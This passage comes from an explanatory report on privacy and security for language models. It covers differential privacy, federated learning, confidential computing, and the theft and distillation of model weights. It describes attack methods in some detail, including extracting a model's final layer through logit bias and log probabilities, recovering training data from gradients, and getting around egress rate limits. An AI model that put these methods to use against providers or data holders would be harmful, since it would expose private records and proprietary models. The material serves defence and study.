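new weights = old weights − η × [Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise] / B

where η is the size of the training step. If C is 1, a routine discharge letter with a gradient of length 0.8 is unaffected, while a letter about a rare disease with a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size. Without clipping, a sufficiently unusual letter could have an effect too large for the noise to hide.

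The amount of noise in the total doesn't depend on the batch size, so a larger batch dilutes the noise, which is why private training needs very large batches. Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, is probably the best-documented example. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an average batch of 517,989 text sequences, 100,000 training steps and a noise multiplier σ of about 0.61.

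That noise is smaller than the largest contribution one sequence can make, so someone who watched a single step and knew that the sequence was in the batch might well detect its contribution. Random sampling provides much of the protection. The training data held about 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, so each batch included roughly one sequence in 25,000. A given sequence would have been in about four of the 100,000 batches, and an attacker would not know which ones.

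Adding up a separate ε for each of the 100,000 steps would give a total too large to be useful. VaultGemma's developers used an accounting program that tracks the full distribution of the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely an output is with the sequence than without it. The random noise helps an attacker at some steps and misleads him at others, so the losses partly cancel out. A developer usually chooses ε, δ and the length of training first, then calculates how much noise they require.

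### The limit on membership inference

The definition leads directly to a limit on how well membership inference can work. Let S be the set of all models for which the attacker would conclude that a particular letter was in the training data. If the hospital trained on the letter, the probability that its model is in S is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR). If it trained without the letter, that probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). Substituting these into the definition gives

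TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

This limit applies to every attack, including those not yet invented. It holds even if the attacker has the model's weights and knows all the other records in the training data.

With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, the limits are:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% |
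| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit |

For ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. Swapping D and D′ in the definition gives a second limit, but it still allows a true-positive rate of 99.97%.

Suppose again that an attacker has letters about 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data. At ε = 2, an attack with a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag at most about seven of those 1,000, along with 99 people who were not in the data. However, the guarantee is weaker against someone who has good reason to suspect a particular person. An employee who thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague's letter was in the data could become up to 88% sure.

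A model with ε = 8 may still resist every attack that testers try, because the limit describes the worst case, and real attackers usually know less than that case assumes. But the hospital would then be relying on the tests, much as it would without differential privacy. A single value of ε also leaves out some detail. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which examines the 2020 US census, disputes the common belief that one number must summarise the guarantee, and gives different guarantees for different kinds of inference an attacker might attempt.

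### What one unit of protection covers

The guarantee protects one unit of data, which the developer chooses. The unit might be a sequence of text, a document or everything from one person. If it is a letter, the two datasets in the definition differ by one letter. A patient with four letters then has four units, so at ε = 2 per letter her combined ε could be as high as 8, which gives no useful limit at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

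The hospital can protect whole patients by grouping the letters by patient and clipping each patient's combined gradient. This reduces accuracy, because there are fewer patients than letters and the noise has to hide a larger contribution from each one. Even then, the guarantee would not fully cover information about a patient that appears in her relatives' records.

VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's software split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a sequence may contain part of a document or several people's posts. Each repeated copy of a sequence also counts as a separate unit, and Google sampled some documents up to seven times. The value of δ looks tiny, but it is roughly one divided by the number of sequences, so it is less cautious than it appears. (Gaussian noise does not normally fail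 by publishing a whole record, as the algorithm in the earlier example did.)

In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but that it can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain. They add that protecting whole users would be better where the developer knows which data belongs to whom. The hospital knows which data belongs to each patient, so it should probably choose the patient as its unit of protection.

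### Does VaultGemma memorise anything?

Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training data samples and checking whether the model produced the next 50. Google found no memorisation, even when it counted near matches. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some text.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on text it was more likely to have memorised, using 14,460 sequences that each occurred at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, about 30% less than Gemma 2 2B (10.9%) and Llama 3.2 1B (10.7%). Neither comparison is perfect, since Gemma 2 2B is a larger model and Meta trained Llama on different data. With five attempts at each sequence, VaultGemma completed 9.8%.

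These results are compatible with Google's guarantee, which limits the influence of a single sequence and is much weaker for text that occurs many times. Diwan and colleagues could not confirm that the sequences were in VaultGemma's training data. But in one case the model correctly produced the second half of a cryptographic hash, which has no pattern to guess from, so the hash was almost certainly in the training data. They also tried 200 prompts asking for contact details and found real people's information in two answers, though they acknowledge that this doesn't prove memorisation.

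The same limitation applies to paragraphs that doctors copy between the hospital's notes. If the unit of protection is a single letter, a paragraph copied into twenty letters counts as twenty units, which is another reason to make the patient the unit.

### What private training costs

VaultGemma performs considerably worse than a recent model of the same size. The technical report gives these scores, in percent:

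| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier, although it did worse than GPT-2 on HellaSwag. Some of the performance gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 data and training recipe rather than from private training.

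Sinha and McKenna found that, for a given amount of computing power, private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training. Raising ε brings diminishing returns unless the developer also has more data or computing power. A hospital with ten years of letters therefore can't expect ε = 2 to give it the same results as Google, which trained on trillions of tokens.

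Private training can also make a model state more falsehoods. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J 6B, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on some of the same topics. Software then split each article into claims and checked them against the Wikipedia original. On AI topics that were new to the model, the software found support for 37.7% of claims after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, compared with 32.9% before any fine-tuning. The difference at ε = 16 was not statistically significant on these topics, but human annotators also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

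Ramesh and colleagues suggest this happens because the noise spreads the model's predictions over more possible words, including wrong ones, so the model may write something false rather than leave something out. VaultGemma also made more unsupported claims than the ordinary Gemma models. On science topics it scored 39.5%, about the same as GPT-2 XL (39.1%), although Google probably trained VaultGemma on those articles, which did not exist when OpenAI released GPT-2.

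In another experiment, the researchers trained the original GPT-2 on invented facts about the capitals of fictional places. At ε = 13 or below, the model did not learn a fact even when the fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. This threshold probably doesn't apply to much larger datasets, since VaultGemma learned many facts at ε = 2.

For the hospital, the damage depends on what the assistant needs to learn from the letters. The assistant can read a patient's blood pressure in the retrieved chart, so it doesn't need to store it in the weights. Ramesh and colleagues also found that private fine-tuning caused no significant loss of knowledge from the original, non-private pre-training. The hospital could therefore use private fine-tuning to teach the assistant the usual format and style of discharge letters, and rely on retrieval for facts. It would still need to check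 the drafts for errors.

The VaultGemma report warns that private fine-tuning can create a false sense of security because it does not protect the pre-training data. This is a good reason not to call the whole assistant private, but it matters less for the hospital's own letters, as long as the original developer never had them.

### How to check a claim of differential privacy

NIST published the final version of its guidelines, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), in March 2025 as Special Publication 800-226. NIST hopes they will help organisations judge claims by software vendors, such as a claim that nobody could re-identify a person in a database. The 2023 draft suggests several questions for the hospital to ask:

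- What are ε and δ? Two guarantees with the same ε are not directly comparable if they have different values of δ.
- What is the unit of protection? A guarantee for each letter is not directly comparable with a guarantee for each patient.
- Does the total cover every release from the same data, including earlier models and published statistics?
- Who sees the raw data before the software adds noise, and does the hospital trust them?
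- Did the developer use an established software library? Near and Darais compare differential privacy to cryptography, which is easy to get wrong.
- How does the hospital store the original data? A breach of the raw records would nullify the guarantee.

Suppose one vendor offers ε = 2 for each letter and another offers ε = 6 for each patient, with the same δ. Despite its higher ε, the second offers a better guarantee to a patient with ten letters, because her combined ε under the first could be 20.

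The guidelines don't give one correct balance between privacy and usefulness. Gary Howarth, one of the authors, said in NIST's announcement that organisations have to decide on this balance each time they apply the technique. He also said that small groups tend to stand out and may need more noise, which can make the results for them less accurate.

### Federated learning

Differential privacy limits what the finished model reveals, but it doesn't remove the need to gather the training data. With federated learning, three hospitals that don't want to share their records can train a model together while each keeps its records where they are. A coordinator sends the current weights to each hospital, which trains the model briefly on its own records and sends back the change in the weights, called an update. The coordinator averages the updates, usually counting those from hospitals with more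 records more heavily, and the process repeats.

The coordinator never receives a patient's letter, but an update can reveal a good deal about the data behind it. Consider a very simple model with an output y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where x₁ is a patient's age and x₂ is her blood sugar. Let e be the rate at which the error changes as y changes. The gradients for the three numbers in the model are then:

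- for w₁, e × x₁
- for w₂, e × x₂
- for b, e

If a hospital trains a model on one patient's data and sends the coordinator the gradients 31, 4.55 and 0.5, the coordinator can divide the first two by the third to recover the patient's age, 62, and her blood sugar, 9.1.

The problem persists with larger batches, which mix many patients together, and with large models, which are more complicated. An attacker can start with invented text, calculate its gradient, and adjust the text until its gradient resembles the real one. In many language models, the gradient also reveals which words were in the batch, because a word's row in the model's input table has a nonzero gradient only if the word appeared there. A dishonest coordinator may be able to extract more by sending out weights designed to make the updates revealing.

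### Secure aggregation

The coordinator needs only the total of the updates. Secure aggregation lets it calculate that total without seeing any hospital's own update. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One hospital adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own.

Suppose the updates from hospitals A, B and C are the single numbers 4, 7 and 1. A and B share the mask 20, A and C share 5, and B and C share 9.

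| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +20 + 5 | 29 |
| B | 7 | −20 + 9 | −4 |
| C | 1 | −5 − 9 | −13 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The coordinator receives 29, −4 and −13. Each mask occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the masks cancel when the coordinator adds the three numbers. In a real system, each update contains millions of numbers or more, and each number gets its own mask. The arithmetic also wraps round at a fixed large number, like the hours on a clock, so a masked number looks completely random.

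If C loses its connection before sending anything, the numbers from A and B add up to 25 instead of 11, because their masks with C have not cancelled. In practical systems, each hospital therefore splits the secrets behind its masks into pieces and distributes them among the others in advance. If enough hospitals remain, they can combine their pieces to reconstruct the missing masks.

Secure aggregation doesn't protect a hospital if all the others cooperate with the coordinator, since they can subtract their own updates from the total. With only two hospitals, each can work out the other's update by subtracting its own. The total and the finished model can also reveal information about patients, particularly when there are few participants. The hospitals can reduce this risk by clipping their updates and adding noise before they send them, which combines secure aggregation with differential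 privacy.

### Confidential computing

The hospital runs its assistant on rented servers. Encryption protects the charts in transit and in storage, but the processor must decrypt them to run the model. An employee of the server company might then be able to copy the readable text from memory. Confidential computing runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that encrypts its memory and isolates the work from the rest of the machine.

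The hospital also needs evidence that it is sending data to such an environment and that the right software is running inside. This evidence is called attestation, and it usually works like this:

1. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint, along with a new public encryption key, using a secret attestation key.
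3. The hospital's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
4. If both are correct, it encrypts the chart with the public key, so that only the protected environment can read it.

Attestation shows which software is running, but that software can still have bugs, and somebody has to check that the approved version doesn't save or leak the charts. The same hardware can also help hide model weights from the server's operator.

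Apple applies this idea to the AI features on its phones and computers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service in which a user's device encrypts each request only for servers shown to be running publicly listed software. The servers keep no general-purpose logs, allow administrators no remote access, and delete a user's data after sending the answer. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the company publishes the software for outside inspection within 90 days of listing it and has released the source code of some components.

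Apple also inspects server hardware before installation to guard against attackers with physical access, and it tries to ensure that someone who compromises one server can't choose whose requests reach it. An outside company hides the user's internet address, and each request carries a single-use credential that does not identify the user. An attacker would have to compromise much of the system to target one person.

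The security firm Trail of Bits, in *PCC* (2024), found this last idea interesting but said attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Users still have to trust Apple not to certify a dishonest server. Publishing the software and having outside audits, such as Ernst & Young's examination of some of Apple's controls (Apple's *SOC 3*, 2025), both help but don't remove the need for that trust.

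Google runs a similar service, described in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025). The user's device checks a server running on protected AMD hardware and relies on that server to check the machines behind it, including Google's own AI chips. Google published fingerprints of the software and hired an outside auditor, but in November 2025 it was still planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

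### Physical attacks in 2025

In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat several of the main confidential-computing products. Their attack, TEE.fail, places a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory to record the traffic. SecurityWeek reported that the parts cost under $1,000.

TEE.fail exploits a weakness in how Intel and AMD chips encrypt memory. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same place always looks the same when encrypted. An attacker can watch for repeated patterns and use them to work out secret keys. According to The Hacker News (2025), researchers extracted cryptographic keys from Intel and AMD environments, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines. Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, used a similar approach but worked only on DDR4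 memory. TEE.fail works on its successor, DDR5, which the newest server products use.

A stolen attestation key is especially damaging because the attacker can use it to sign false evidence. A dishonest server company could tell the hospital that the hospital's charts were going to a protected environment, then read them on an ordinary machine. The researchers also used stolen keys to run AI programs without Nvidia's protection for AI chips while still passing the attestation check.

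Intel and AMD published advisories, but neither planned to fix the problem, according to SC Media. Both companies consider physical attacks of this kind outside what their products are meant to prevent. That limit is reasonable if the main worry is a remote hacker, who can't attach an interposer. It is less satisfactory for a hospital that wants protection from the server company itself, whose staff can reach the machines. The hospital would need other evidence about who can enter the building and whether anyone has tampered with the servers.

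Apple later extended its service to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel and Nvidia products of the kinds TEE.fail affects. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company doesn't rely on confidential computing alone there. It keeps a permanent record of the servers in use and, for the most sensitive components, requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent vendors. A stolen Intel key would probably not be enough to impersonate one of these servers. However, Apple said it would introduce the full set of protections gradually.

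### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption allows a server to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The hospital would encrypt a chart and send it to the server, which would run the model and return an encrypted answer that only the hospital could read. Even an employee with an interposer would see only encrypted data.

A toy example shows why this is possible. Suppose the hospital disguises 3 as 2³ and 4 as 2⁴. If the server multiplies the disguised numbers, it gets 2⁷, which the hospital can turn back into 7. The server has added 3 and 4 without working on them directly. Anyone could undo this disguise, so real schemes rely on difficult mathematical problems and add randomness. Fully homomorphic schemes support both addition and multiplication, which a server can combine to calculate or approximate almost any function, including a language model.

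The obstacle is the amount of computing required. Each encrypted number is much larger than the original, every operation takes far longer, and the server must regularly refresh the encrypted numbers before the randomness in them makes the result unreadable. To illustrate, if encryption made a model 10,000 times slower, which is plausible, a model that normally takes a hundredth of a second per token would take 100 seconds per token, or more than eight hours for a 300-token answer.

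Confidential computing typically slows a large model by a modest percentage, because the processor still works on unencrypted numbers. For now, it is the more practical choice for a chatbot, although the hospital has to trust the hardware and its manufacturer. Homomorphic encryption makes more sense for small calculations, such as adding up encrypted test results from several hospitals.

### What each technique leaves exposed

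These techniques protect data from different people, so organisations often combine them. Google, for example, produces some of its usage statistics by processing individual data inside protected hardware and giving its staff only differentially private totals.

| Technique | What it protects | From whom | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | Each unit's influence on the model | Anyone who queries the model or has its weights | The original records, users' prompts, and facts that occur in many units |
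| Federated learning | The original records, which stay with their holders | The coordinator and the other participants | The updates and the finished model |
| Secure aggregation | Each participant's update | The coordinator, unless enough participants help it | The total of the updates and the finished model |
| Confidential computing | Data during processing | The server's operator and its other customers | Data on hardware that someone has physically attacked, leaks through faulty approved software, and the model's answers |
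| Homomorphic encryption | Inputs and results during processing | The server's operator, even with physical access | Training data that the model repeats in its decrypted answers |

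## How models are stolen and how they are protected

A model can be stolen even though its owner still has a copy. Someone who can only query the model may be able to calculate a small part of its weights. Someone who collects enough of its answers can train another model to imitate it, which is called distillation. Someone who gets into the servers can copy the weight file and so obtain the model itself. The defences differ because a provider has to let customers query the model, but hardly anyone needs a copy of the weight file.

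### Calculating weights from a model's answers

A language model chooses its next token in two stages. Most of the model turns the prompt into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. The final layer, a table of weights W with one row for each token in the vocabulary, then turns the hidden state into one score per token:

scores = W × hidden state

A standard function converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers.

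Because of this difference in size, a model's scores can reveal the size of its hidden state. Suppose a tiny model has four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, a and b, and its final layer gives the tokens the scores a, b, a + b and a − b. Anyone who collects a few lists of scores can see that the first two scores always determine the other two, so all four must come from only two numbers.

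Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied the same reasoning to commercial models:

1. The attacker sends more than h random prompts and records the full list of scores for each.
2. The attacker puts the lists together in a matrix and calculates its singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction.
3. After the first h singular values, the rest drop almost to zero, leaving only rounding errors. Counting the large ones gives h.
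4. The same calculation produces a matrix equal to W × G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix.

On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the count stopped rising at 2,048 even when the researchers sent more prompts. On GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of the official 768, but the model turned out to use only 757 of its dimensions.

The attacker can't remove G, because multiplying W by G and the hidden state by the inverse of G produces exactly the same scores. Many final layers therefore fit the answers equally well. Researchers describe this as recovering the layer "up to a linear transformation".

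No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned every score. OpenAI's service returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers steer the output by adding a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker could combine these two features to recover the missing scores. Suppose the attacker adds 20 to an unlikely token's score, which lifts it into the top five. If its log probability is now 12 higher than that of the token that normally comes first, its original score must have been 8 lower than that token's. One query could reveal four scores this way. Finding a hidden dimension of 2,048 takes slightly more than 2,048 scores for each of slightly more than 2,048 prompts, which is about a million queries at four scores per query.

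OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models and confirmed the sizes that the researchers found. Carlini and colleagues give these costs:

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
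| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The last three prices are estimates because the researchers chose not to extract those layers. They deleted the data from the two layers they did extract.

### What the attack missed, and how providers responded

The final layer is a small part of a model and cannot run a chatbot on its own. In LLaMA 7B it would have 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer they extracted, and no obvious way to extract the earlier layers, whose calculations are not linear. The hidden dimension does give some indication of a model's overall size, which developers often keep secret.

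*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) refines the earlier geometric analysis by using the fact that many models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length. This puts the scores on an ellipsoid and removes about half of the uncertainty in G. The paper also describes how the shape of the scores can reveal a bottleneck one layer further down, which gives information about that layer's design but does not recover its weights.

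After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces so that the attack either fails or costs more. One option is to prevent customers from using the bias and seeing log probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding the log probabilities entirely doesn't stop it, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model just begins to choose it, which reveals how far the token's score was below the top score. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query for the original attack.

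Removing the bias feature blocks these attacks but also breaks legitimate uses, such as forcing a model to answer in a fixed format. Carlini and colleagues suggest a list of banned tokens as a compromise. A provider can also add noise to the scores, which somewhat reduces quality, or pad the final layer with fake dimensions so that the model looks wider than it is.

### Copying what a model can do

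Distillation copies what a model does without any of this algebra. A rival of the imaginary hospital could send the hospital's assistant 20,000 invented charts, save the summaries, and fine-tune a downloaded model to produce the same summaries from the same charts. The new model would have different weights and perhaps a different design. It wouldn't agree with the original on every input, but the rival only needs it to summarize charts about as well.

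Besides collecting answers, a distiller can have the stronger model write out its reasoning step by step, which gives the weaker model a worked solution to imitate. The distiller can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts, then reward the attempts with high grades during training.

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) calls this legitimate but accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude, Anthropic's model, without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

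| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and rewritten answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding and computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million, through almost 25,000 accounts | Not specified in eWeek's account |

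DeepSeek's total of 150,000 exchanges is surprisingly small. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be 150 million tokens, while pre-training uses trillions. 150 million tokens is plenty for fine-tuning a model in a few skills, but DeepSeek must have got the model's general knowledge of language from somewhere else.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses, payment patterns and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax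 moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

### How strong the evidence is

The US government has since made broader accusations. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and say the Chinese government probably knew about it.

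The agencies say that DeepSeek gathered data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but their list of sources includes GPT-5, which OpenAI didn't release until August 2025. Either the dates or the list must be wrong. The mistake doesn't refute the general charge, but it is careless, given that the agencies are asking readers to trust evidence they can't inspect.

On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation as well (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI linked the activity to more than 15,000 users and traced a central group of them to people connected with Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The article also reports a newer claim, from anonymous sources, that Moonshot and DeepSeek relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra for their latest models.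 Nobody has published server logs or training data to support that claim.

IBTimes UK reports that Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation. China's government has also rejected the accusations and promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses the accusations to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

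The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic competes with these companies and argues in the same post that its findings support export controls on chips. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, says OpenAI and Anthropic heavily championed the US investigation. Still, the mass querying probably happened, since several American companies report similar traffic and Anthropic's account is specific. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures don't measure how much the querying contributed to the Chinese models. The agencies' word "core" therefore goes beyond the public evidence.

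### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary practice

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST publication, calls distillation attacks "intellectual property theft". The legal position is less clear. OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models. IBTimes UK notes that the distillation allegations are mainly about breaches of such agreements, and no court has established a breach. Copyright is an awkward basis for a claim because US law generally protects only work with a human author.

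Critics also argue that these companies are poorly placed to complain. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that US developers have been widely accused of training their models on other people's work without permission. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, places the affair in a long debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. American developers may also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the US company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. However, Moonshot publishes that model's weights, so Thinking Machines would not have needed a false account to use it.

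It seems fairest to judge each act separately. Opening thousands of accounts under false pretences is deceptive, whatever one thinks of distillation. A customer who signs up honestly and then trains a competing model on the answers has broken a promise. It is harder to say what a lab has done wrong if it never agreed to the terms, for instance because it bought logs of other people's conversations, a practice Tom's Hardware has reported. A developer that trained on books without asking their authors is in a weak position to argue that learning from someone's published output is always theft.

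Anthropic also has an objection that doesn't depend on ownership. It says illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as refusals to help with biological weapons. This is plausible, because a distiller chooses which answers to train on and has little reason to collect refusals. But a distiller could add its own safeguards, so the finished model has to be tested to determine how dangerous it is.

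### Why the weight file matters most

A thief who takes the weight file has the model itself rather than an imitation. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model, by contrast, costs a fraction of a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need the model's design, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Once the thief can run the model, the owner can't monitor its use, refuse a request or close an account. The thief also has any personal data that the model memorised.

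RAND argues that the model file is easier to protect than other secrets, partly because a frontier model takes up terabytes, while an engineer can memorise the design. Most staff also need only the model's outputs, so a company can make them use an interface that runs the model without letting them copy it. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, covers the know-how behind a model, which a person can give away in a short conversation or by letting someone see a screen.

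### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of AI companies. It identified 38 ways to reach a model's weights and estimated which attackers could manage each one, according to the summary in Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. (Irregular is a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study.) RAND sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and pairs each class with a security level (SL) that should probably stop it.

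| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | A student tries passwords from an old leak |
| SL2 | A professional who attacks opportunistically | A criminal sends the same fake login page to a thousand companies |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | A gang bribes an administrator |
| SL4 | A leading state's cyber agency in a routine operation | A spy agency breaks into a supplier to reach its customers |
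| SL5 | The most capable states, treating the theft as a top priority | An agency combines recruited staff, altered hardware and unknown software flaws |

Each level describes the defence needed against a given kind of attacker. A company has to judge separately which attackers to expect, based on what its model can do and who would want it. The imaginary hospital downloaded a model that anyone can have, so hiding the original weights would be pointless. Its fine-tuned version needs protecting because it may contain patients' details, but a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to make stealing it a priority, so SL2 or SL3 would be a sensible aim.

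SL5 is still mostly a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to set out its requirements for data centres, in a form that lets developers work without losing too much productivity. Current practice may fall some way short of this. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' own laptops, though this is becoming less common.

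Some developers have described their security measures publicly. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, it listed more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve any access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store them. It did not claim that these controls would stop a state trying to steal the weights. Outsiders can use such announcements to compare what companies promise, but can't tell from them how well the controls work.

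### What the draft NIST guidance adds

NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. It covers the computing environment of AI data centres and compares them with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. Guo and Tomlinson say there are no established standards for AI data centres yet, and they intend the draft as groundwork.

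They divide a data centre into four zones, for access, management, computing and data storage. Most of the advice on theft concerns the access zone, where an "AI gateway" receives customers' requests and returns the answers. Operators should record queries and responses there and look for signs of distillation. Inside, they should apply "zero trust", checking every user, device and program on every request, even those from within the network. That way, a thief who takes over one component does not automatically reach the weights.

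Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as possible insiders, alongside employees and contractors, because agents act on their own and have real permissions. They also warn that on shared hardware, if an AI chip's memory isn't cleared properly after one customer's job, the next customer may be able to read what remains. Confidential computing helps protect weights from the data centre's own staff, but the physical attacks of 2025 exposed its limits.

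The draft does not cover the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain or the vetting of staff, which NIST plans to address separately. A company could therefore follow all of the guidance and still have its weights stolen by a technician with physical access to the hardware. The guidance is voluntary, but a law firm writing on Mondaq thinks the final version may end up in government procurement rules and private contracts, as earlier NIST publications have.

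### Slowing the weights down at the exit

Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security data centres can limit how fast data enter and leave. The idea exploits the size of the file. The time needed to send it out is

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes / rate in bits per second

At 10 gigabits a second, a thief can copy a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes. An intruder who starts at night will probably finish before anyone reads the alert. At 10 megabits a second, copying the same model takes about 18.5 days, which gives the security team time to notice and cut the connection.

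Customers might not notice the limit, because text uses little bandwidth. If a token takes four bytes, 10 megabits a second can carry about 300,000 tokens a second. A thief has to share that capacity with the legitimate answers, and one who used only 1% of it to avoid attention would need about five years to copy the model, which would be obsolete by then.

There are several ways to weaken the arithmetic:

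- The thief can shrink the file first. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the model slightly worse but cuts 18.5 days to under five.
- The limit has to apply to the whole site. With ten exits of 10 megabits each, the original file is gone in less than two days.
- Small models get little protection. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes and would leave in about three and a half hours.
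- Developers have to move weights between their own data centres, and this needs a fast route that the limit doesn't cover. Thieves will look for that route.
- Two terabytes fit on a drive that a person can put in a pocket.

A traffic limit is therefore worth having for a very large model, provided that someone monitors the connection and staff can't copy the model to an external drive. It doesn't protect against distillation. Even at 1,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would total only about 64 gigabytes, and they were sent as ordinary answers to apparently ordinary customers.

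### Known leaks of leading models

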